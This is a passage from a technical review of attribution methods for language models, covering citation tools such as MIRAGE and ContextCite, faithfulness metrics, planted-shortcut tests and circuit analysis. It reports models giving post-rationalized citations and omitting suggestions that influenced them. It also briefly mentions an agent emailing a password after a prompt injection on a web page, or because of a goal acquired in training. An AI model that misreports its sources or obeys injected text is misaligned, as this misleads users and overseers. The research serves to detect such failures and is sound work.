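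2. For each marked token $y$, find the token $y'$ that the model would have written there without the documents. Score every document token $c$ by the gradient norm $\lVert \nabla_c\,(P(y) - P(y')) \rVert$.
3. Keep the highest-scoring document tokens, either the top three or the top 5%.
4. Cite every document that contains one of them, and combine the citations of all marked tokens in a sentence.

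Both probabilities in step 2 come from the run with documents, so the formula contrasts two words in the same context. But if the model would have written the same word without the documents, $y$ and $y'$ are identical and the formula gives every document token a score of zero.

The threshold in step 1 has two versions. The calibrated one is a fixed value, chosen because it best matched human annotations on 142 examples. The uncalibrated one is PECoRe's relative threshold, set at one standard deviation above the answer's average, so it can mark tokens even if the documents had almost no effect. Step 3 also uses a relative cutoff, which always keeps some document tokens, so every marked token produces at least one citation.

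### Agreement with judgements of support

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on a small multilingual model's answers to short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They kept the 1,144 test examples for which they could make the model reproduce the annotated answer. They compared MIRAGE with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another and works mainly in English.

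| Method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Entailment model | 68.0% |
| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 86.7% |

MIRAGE did about as well as the entailment model without needing a second large model or a translation system. However, the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether it influenced the model, so the figures measure plausibility. We would expect high agreement if MIRAGE is accurate and the model usually draws its answers from documents that support them, but the test doesn't establish either condition.

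The second test used long answers to questions from a Reddit forum and compared MIRAGE with self-citation, where the model is asked to add citations as it writes. Of the two models tested, both from 2023, Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%. Qi and colleagues removed the models' citations and let MIRAGE add its own to the same answers. The table shows the results for the uncalibrated version of MIRAGE with the top 5% of document tokens.

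| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr, MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2, MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the gain is in recall. Self-citation has low recall partly because a sentence without a citation scores zero. With LLaMA 2, MIRAGE's citations were less precise than the model's own. These answers had no human annotations, so the entailment model was used to label citations as right or wrong, which means this test also measures whether the cited documents support the answer.

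In one example, the question was how a library bar code sets off the alarm. According to one retrieved document, which was about burglar alarms, someone who sets off the siren by accident can stop it by entering a code on the keypad. Zephyr wrote that entering the code can prevent false alarms, and cited the document. The entailment model accepted this citation, although stopping an alarm is not the same as preventing one. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence.

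But MIRAGE is supposed to find influence, and by that standard its result may well be wrong. The document mentions both a code and a keypad, which have little to do with library books, so the model probably took the idea from it and garbled it. In another sample, the model wrote correctly that a password entered at the keypad cancels the alarm, and MIRAGE traced that sentence to the same document. An empty result means no token in the sentence reached the threshold in step 1. Perhaps the model would have written similar words anyway, or larger divergences elsewhere in the answer raised the threshold. Removing the document and measuring the probability of the sentence would help to decide between these explanations.

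### Citations in current systems

Newer models rarely get the format of citations wrong, but the sources they cite often don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research tasks that draw on many web pages. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but factual accuracy was only 39% to 77%. These figures also depend on who checks the citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had language models judge whether sources supported claims, on a deliberately difficult set in which only 18.4% did. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to say which was best.

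Wallat and colleagues were more concerned with faithfulness, and reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. They planted words from the model's answer in a document it had not cited, then asked the question again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and a control without planted words. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 3% on web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

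These results show that citations can follow superficial matches. They are weaker evidence that the original citations were unfaithful, because the planted words repeat part of the answer, which is some reason to cite the altered document.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They swapped internal activations between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document and measured the effect on the model's tendency to open a citation. Much depended on whether the subject of the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The decision to cite may therefore run partly in parallel with the process that finds the answer, at least for simple questions about a single fact.

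### Removing documents at random

ContextCite ignores the model's own citations and its internal activations, and measures what happens when parts of the context are missing. The parts are usually sentences:

1. Remove each sentence with a probability of one half, and record the probability $p$ that the model assigns to its original response. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different random choices.
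2. Fit a linear model to the results, where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if not:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

3. Use the weights $w_j$ as attribution scores.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

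Random removal also handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact, and the response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. For ContextCite, the left side of the equation is −2.2 when both sentences are removed and 2.2 in the other three cases, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 2.2.

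In tests on question answering and summarization, ContextCite with 32 runs generally predicted the effects of removing text as well as or better than leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to select the most relevant sentences and have the model answer again from those alone, which improved the answers. ContextCite can also be used to trace malicious instructions hidden in a document.

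Later methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by searching the context hierarchically and using a smaller model to screen out unimportant parts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which scores a source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from the response, with one learned coefficient per attention head. AT2 fits these coefficients on 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each.

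| Method | Computation for each statement |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per source |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| MIRAGE | Two forward passes, and one backward pass per marked token |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of a forward pass, after training that costs about 64,000 forward passes |

After about 2,000 statements, AT2 has used less total compute, including its training, than ContextCite with 32 runs per statement. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model for every statement, even on a Phi model for which the plain average of all attention weights did badly. So attention weights can predict the effect of removing text, if experiments have first shown which heads to rely on.

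### When the model already knows the fact

Suppose the model in the redundancy example also learned the fact in training, so the response has a probability of 0.9 even with both sentences removed. All four results are then identical, and ContextCite gives both sentences a weight of zero. The model's memory is another source of the fact, but ContextCite can't remove it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider zero the right score for a statement that came from memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, consider it a failure, because a user can't tell a passage whose content the model already knew from an irrelevant one. They further trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity texts, then compared each with its original version. For each of the benchmark's 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they supplied three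 passages from the training texts and three from texts not used in this training.

Trinh and colleagues tested the methods ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. The passage rankings from before and after the extra training overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also used the methods' scores to guess whether each passage came from the training texts. The best result was 0.52, and random guessing would give 0.50.

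They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already knows what a passage contains. The rankings don't prove this, because the extra training gave the models another source for the answers, so the passages' real influence may have changed. The guessing test has a similar problem, because it uses only questions that the trained model can answer without any passages, so perhaps none of the six passages mattered. If none did, even a method that measured influence perfectly could do no better than chance. The objection about users still holds, because a low score has two possible meanings and users can't tell from the score which applies.

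In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts in the retrieved passages instead of removing them. They replaced a number, typically a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared and asked the question again. An answer with the false number came from the passages, and one with the original number came from memory. Of the answers that could be classified, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters) and 15.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

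These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% for dates shifted by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for dates shifted by 120 to 200 years. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have rejected a date that looked wrong, even though it would have relied on the original passage.

Entailment models could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages, apparently because they did not detect that the number in the answer differed from the one in the passage. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to a model answering from memory and then choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That can happen in ordinary use, but in this experiment no passage still contained the original date.

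Abbas and colleagues also compared attribution methods by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, reached 0.51. Leave-one-out averaged about 0.61. The best signals reached 0.79 by comparing the model's predictions at the position of the disputed number with and without the passages. MIRAGE's first step makes much the same comparison, but Abbas and colleagues did not test MIRAGE.

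Even this signal mostly detects whether the model could produce the original value without any passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do so in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it still followed the altered passages. Across the 220 cases, the AUC was only 0.65.

### Training models to report what they used

Another approach is to train the model to report its own sources. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, do this with a procedure called CREDIT. They give a model a question along with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, then ask the question four more times without that information. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it had the information, but at most once in the four attempts without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave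 a different answer when it had the information, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the attempts without it.

The training examples are the model's own responses, with only the last line rewritten. That line names the information if it was influential and otherwise states that the model relied on nothing it was given. The table shows results for user suggestions on 1,708 questions. An omission means the model did not mention an influential suggestion, and a false attribution means it credited a suggestion that was not influential.

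| Model | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 32% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 26% | 12% |

On a smaller test set of trivia questions, training Qwen3-8B reduced omissions from 100% to 14% but raised false attributions from 1% to 14%. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not help, because the model did not repeat the acknowledgement in its final answer.

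A crude rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does nearly as well overall as the trained models. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on influential and non-influential cases) is 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 for the trained models. But among answers that match the suggestion, the rule always gives credit, so it scores 0.50, no better than chance. The three main trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on those answers, so they had learned to do more than check for a match.

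The training also helped with retrieved text. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer to a science question, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in three training runs. This required varied training data, since a version trained only on user suggestions did worse than the untrained model on these passages. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the trained models reached only 0.75 to 0.79, mostly because they failed to mention pieces that influenced their answers.

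Zhou and colleagues' definition of influence is also a problem for RAG, where several retrieved documents often contain the same fact. Their test removes one piece of information at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it finds no influence when two documents each give the answer. By this definition, the model should report that it relied on neither document, even if it could not have answered with both removed.

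## How faithfulness is tested and what the comparisons show

Zhou and colleagues had to decide what counts as influence before they could train a model to report it. Anyone who evaluates an attribution method has the same problem, because nobody can look up how much a large model relied on each word. Researchers therefore test a method indirectly by deleting the words it ranks highest, comparing it with other methods, planting a cue that the model has to use, or asking people which words should matter. In the past, researchers often ran no formal tests. Of the 50 papers that *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviewed, 32 had no standard evaluation or only an informal one.

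### Deleting words in order

The premise of a deletion test is that removing the words a model relied on should change its output more than removing other words. Researchers remove the words one after another and average the change:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the text after removing the first $i$ words in the chosen order, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Removing the highest-scoring words first gives the method's comprehensiveness, for which higher is better. Removing the lowest-scoring words first gives its sufficiency, for which lower is better.

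Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with simple sums that these scores depend on the model as well as on the method. Suppose four words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1, and an attribution method gives exactly these numbers. Deleting the words in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75. In another model the contributions are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the method again gives them exactly. The drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but the second scores higher because the model relies on fewer words.

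It follows that a higher score on one model than on another doesn't mean that the explanations of the first are more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that had compared models in this way. Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion could produce for the given model and text, and to rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

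In the first model the possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75, and in the second from 0.35 to 0.90, so both perfect attributions now get a comprehensiveness of 1. A text of $N$ words has $N!$ possible orders, so for longer texts the search covers only the most promising ones. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text on BERT.

Edin and colleagues applied the correction to twelve classifiers, eight attribution methods and five datasets, and it often changed which model looked most faithful. On news articles, the rank correlation between the models' old and new comprehensiveness scores was only 0.25. For attribution methods compared on the same model, the correlation was at least 0.81 on every dataset. Deletion tests that compare methods on a single model, such as those for ALTI and DecompX, are therefore fairly safe from this objection. Large differences between models remained after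 the correction. On long Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier.

Normalization doesn't solve the problem of redundant words. Suppose a model's output is 1, of which 0.7 remains as long as either "Many" or "keys" is present, and the other 0.3 remains as long as either of two further words is present. The best ranking for comprehensiveness puts "Many" and "keys" first, and deleting the words in that order lowers the output by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.6. Sufficiency deletes the lowest-ranked words first, and a smaller average fall is better. The same ranking scores 0.4 on this test, but a ranking that deletes one word from each pair first scores 0.325, the best possible. No ranking gets the best score on both tests, so a method can beat another on comprehensiveness and lose to it on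 sufficiency without being wrong about the model.

Deletion tests share blank-out's main weakness, since the output may fall because the text is unnatural rather than because those particular words are missing. The two procedures are so similar that a method may also score well just for resembling blank-out or using the same replacement token.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed a softer test in 2024. They treat each attribution score as a probability. To measure sufficiency, they keep each word with that probability, set the vectors of the other words to zero, and check how close the model's prediction stays to the original. To measure comprehensiveness, they set each word's vector to zero with that probability and check how far the prediction moves. They divide both results by the effect of setting every word's vector to zero.

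Huang and Chan found that this test rewards high scores as such, because a method with a higher average score keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and value zeroing kept 8. The random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and value zeroing got 0.032, although random scores contain no information about the model. Their correction raises each of the $m$ scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

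$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41. With $\alpha = ½$ they become 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

One comparison covered nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five datasets, value zeroing had a sufficiency of 0.495 on one model and 0.463 on the other, compared with 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was 0.766 and 0.516, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores, so on this measure it did slightly worse than random scores on the first model. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained.

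Grad-ELLM, a method that Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, 0.919 and 0.520. The first figure is high largely because of one dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which Grad-ELLM scored 2.4. Scores can exceed 1 because zeroing some of the vectors can move the prediction further than zeroing all of them, which is a sign of how strange these inputs are. Without that dataset, value zeroing would come first with 0.568, just ahead of raw attention with 0.567. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing how many layers it combines separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they used to compare the methods.

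They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which record how often the predicted label flips as words are removed or restored, and repeated the soft tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures below are averages over datasets, and higher is better for every measure except insertion.

| Test | Best method | Value zeroing | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Llama 8B | Value zeroing, 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.231 |
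| Deletion, Mistral 7B | Raw attention, 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.238 |
| Insertion, Llama 8B | DeepLIFT, 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Insertion, Mistral 7B | Gradient norm, 0.140 | 0.162 | 0.224 |
| Soft sufficiency, Llama 70B | Raw attention, 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, Llama 70B | Grad-ELLM, 0.420 | 0.378 | 0.377 |

Across the six tests, five different methods come first, so the best method in one test is often not the best in another. Raw attention from the last layer comes first twice, but it does worse than random scores at finding the cue word in BERT.

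### Agreement between methods

Jain and Wallace judged attention by its agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and many later studies made similar comparisons. These comparisons assume that a new method is probably faithful if it agrees with an established one, which requires the established methods to agree with each other. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested whether they do.

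One study applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and two approximations of SHAP to 500 texts from each of five datasets. Leaving out pairs of methods that are similar by design, the average Kendall's τ was 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. On sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 in the LSTM and 0.05 in DistilBERT. Attention rollout had an average τ of 0.17 with these methods in DistilBERT, slightly higher than their average with each other, so its low agreement with them seems a poor reason to reject it.

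If each text had one correct ranking, at most one of these methods could be close to it. Neely and colleagues think it more likely that several rankings can be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no correct way to rank one above the other. Their measure of agreement also counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters, so the score could be low even when two methods agree on the few words that do. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Krishna and others, who named the "disagreement problem", compared only the top-ranked features and still found considerable disagreement.

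The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests instead of agreement. A later version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), recommends trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition for the case at hand. The earlier advice seems better, because choosing the explanation that matches people's intuition selects for plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

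Agreement with blank-out is more informative than agreement with gradients because blank-out scores are measured effects on the model's output. But blank-out removes only one word at a time, so a method that correctly gives credit to both words in "Many keys" would score lower on this comparison.

### Planting a cue

Another way to get a standard is to train a model that must use certain words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. A shortcut is a simple rule that works on the training data but isn't expected to hold elsewhere. Sentiment classifiers, for example, can learn to ignore a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The procedure is as follows:

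1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary and define a rule that links them to the label. In the simplest rule, one token means negative and another means positive.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real texts, label these copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model is right almost every time on a test set where the rule determines every label, and that the second does no better than chance.
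5. Measure how highly each attribution method ranks the planted tokens in the first model.

The experiments also used two rules besides the single-token rule. In one, a token counts only if a certain other token is also present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label. Across three datasets and all three rules, the models with planted shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time on the special test sets, compared with 50% for the models without them. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by less than one percentage point, so the models with shortcuts could still classify ordinary texts.

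Some of the most popular settings of the attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Results could depend heavily on small choices, such as the baseline or whether to take the gradient of the logit or of the probability. In one sentence about a film, the gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one.

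The accuracy check is weaker for the rules that involve two tokens. Every text in the special test set contains both, so a model that ignored the second token of the "also present" rule would still be right every time. Bastings and colleagues put single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, which should discourage the model from ignoring the second one. If the model still ignored it undetected, an attribution method that correctly gave that token a low score would be rated as less faithful.

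The larger doubt is whether results on planted shortcuts apply to ordinary predictions. A planted token is new, perfectly reliable and confined to one position, whereas the evidence in most reviews is spread over many words that also mean other things. Bastings and colleagues raise the same doubt about hand-built networks, such as those Hao used in 2020, which are guaranteed to use certain inputs but rely on artificial data. Their own mix of real and planted data only partly solves this problem. The bracket languages had the same weakness, since the best baseline for them was not the one that agreed best with English grammar. Tests with planted shortcuts are most convincing when the goal is to find an unwanted keyword that a classifier relies on, because that is the situation they imitate.

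### Human and grammatical annotation

Comparing scores with words that people have marked is easy to do and explain, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tests of subject-verb agreement are a variant in which the rules of grammar determine which word is marked. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* is the most careful of these. It uses 29,000 sentences from real text, finds each verb's subject with an automatic parser, and attributes the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms. It includes only sentences that the model gets right. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, which is 1 if the subject always has the highest score and ½ if it always comes second.

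| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Relevance propagation, attention fixed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

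ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is best on Llama. The gradient norm is narrowly ahead on the smaller BERT and no better than chance on the larger Llama model. Sending relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does, helps on BERT and Llama and hurts on GPT-2. The researchers can't explain why the model families differ so much. In Llama, ALTI-Logit also gives a high score to the special token at the start of the text, which suggests that attention sinks are part of the problem.

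The results also depend on the metric. The study tried another one, under which the subject should get a positive score and every other word a zero or negative score. Random scores got 0.50 on it, and AttnLRP got between 0.33 and 0.41. Gradient norms did worst because they are never negative. The metric is at fault for these results, because other words can also support the right verb.

The results also depend on which words are marked as the right answer. An earlier test of ALTI-Logit marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to another clause. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 in that test, and it scores 0.81 when the correct subjects are marked. However, the earlier marking would be right for a model that made every verb agree with the first subject.

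### Why rollout scored 0.71 and then −0.10

Attention rollout shows most clearly how a verdict can depend on the model. For Abnar and Zuidema, its final scores had a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the figure for BERT was −0.10 before fine-tuning and −0.07 afterwards. Both studies tested grammatical agreement on models that were nearly always right, but they differ in several other ways:

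| | Abnar and Zuidema | BERT study |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Training | Only to predict verb number | General text, then optionally agreement |
| Position whose scores they use | The CLS token | The masked word |
| Sentences | Real text, cut off before the verb | BLiMP sentences, with the words after the mask |

Training on the task can't fully explain the difference, because BERT was fine-tuned too. Depth probably doesn't explain it either. DistilBERT has six layers, like the small agreement model, but its rollout scores matched gradients much less closely. This comparison is rough, because DistilBERT was performing a different task, sentiment classification.

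The most likely cause seems to be pretraining on general text, which gives BERT the attention sinks that distort rollout's scores. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, which gives the sinks less weight, made the correlation in BERT positive. But adding the residual connection and the first normalization made it negative again, so sinks aren't the only problem. Nobody seems to have changed one factor at a time, such as by running the small encoder on the BLiMP sentences or applying rollout to BERT's CLS token after training a classifier on it. Until someone does, the 0.71 is best treated as a result about one small network.

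### What the impossibility theorem rules out

All these tests compare methods by experiment, whereas *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what certain methods can reveal about any sufficiently flexible model. The theorem covers methods that are complete (their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, it gives each input the score it would give for that input's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and researchers often cite such properties as a reason to trust these methods.

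The scores from a complete method don't determine how the output would respond to a small change in one input. Suppose two models each have a single input $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0. Model A computes $x/2$. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 2$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. But increasing $x$ a little raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The score misses this difference because it depends on the baseline, which can be far from the input.

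Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. It follows that no rule for reading the scores can reliably distinguish two behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both refer to the worst case over all models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does equally well. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question and that the models can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can.

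Increasing an input with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and changing an input with a score of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

A worst case over all possible models is weak evidence about the models that training produces, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks, none of them language models, on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed inputs by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets. Every method was near chance on images, though the methods were tested there on single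 pixels, which may be too small to matter.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete and don't use a baseline. They are guaranteed to detect the effect of a sufficiently small change, but they can fail for larger ones, and swapping one word for another is rarely a small change. Blank-out isn't complete either, since the scores for "keys" and "cabinet" added up to 0.55 instead of 0.35.

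Rollout and value zeroing also fall outside the theorem. Their normalized scores add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, and value zeroing's scores before normalization are distances between vectors inside the network. Neither method uses the model's prediction, so falling outside the theorem doesn't count in their favour. If we swapped the columns for "is" and "are" in a decoder's output matrix, a word that favoured "are" would now favour "is". If we made the two columns identical, no word would affect the choice between the verbs. Both methods would give the same scores in these two models as in the original.

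SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the inputs, and the theorem doesn't show that they do this incorrectly. With "key" as the baseline for "keys", integrated gradients correctly give that word the whole change in the output, but running the model on both sentences would show the same change. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. The number of runs needed depends on the question. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, for a sensitivity above 90%. Two runs are enough to find out whether "key" instead of "keys" would change the verb.

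## Token attribution and circuit analysis as evidence for safety

Running a model on "The keys to the cabinet" and then on "The key to the cabinet" can show that the noun's number determines the verb, but not how. An attention head may carry the plural from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where a feed-forward network turns it into a higher logit for "are". The head may attend to "keys" because it is the subject, or because it is the first noun. Token attribution would give "keys" a high score in either case. Circuit analysis tries to identify the steps, so it explains an output with a set of components and connections instead of a set of words.

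Token attribution and circuit analysis can both matter for safety. If an agent emails a password to a stranger because it read an instruction to do so on a web page, the words on that page explain the email. But there may be no words in its input that explain the email if the agent sent it because of a goal it acquired in training.

### Patching the connections

Activation patching tests internal steps by experiment:

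1. Run the model on a corrupted sentence, "The key to the cabinet", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the preference for "are" over "is" falls.

If replacing one head's output removes most of the preference, the preference depended on that output. Researchers can also patch a single connection, because the input to each head or feed-forward network is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. They can change component $u$'s contribution to the input of component $v$ and leave its contributions to other components unchanged.

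Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 such connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small. Testing each one takes a forward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original sentence, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (the verb preference with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. The formula is gradient times input with the "key" sentence as the baseline, applied to connections instead of tokens.

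Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore fails in the same way where the function is flat. If an edge carries 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and the receiving unit computes $\min(x, 1)$, EAP predicts no change, although patching lowers the unit's output by 1. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined EAP with integrated gradients to get EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. With five blends, the edge might carry 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the predicted fall is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$.

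To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues kept its edges intact, gave every other edge its corrupted activation and reran the model. They scored the result by

$$f = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full model's on the original sentences and $b'$ the full model's on the corrupted ones. If the full model favours the right verb by 0.6, the corrupted sentences reverse this to −0.6, and the circuit still favours it by 0.42, then $f$ is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. They aimed for at least that with 1% to 2% of the edges.

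On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the word vectors to the first feed-forward network too low, though most of the circuit depends on it. EAP-IG found that edge. EAP-IG was less successful on another task, in which the model should add "Mary" to a sentence that says Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". Both methods reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6 on this task when they used the difference in logits, while circuits based on actual patching passed 0.8.

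The study also warns against judging a circuit by its overlap with another. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

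### Circuits from a single forward pass

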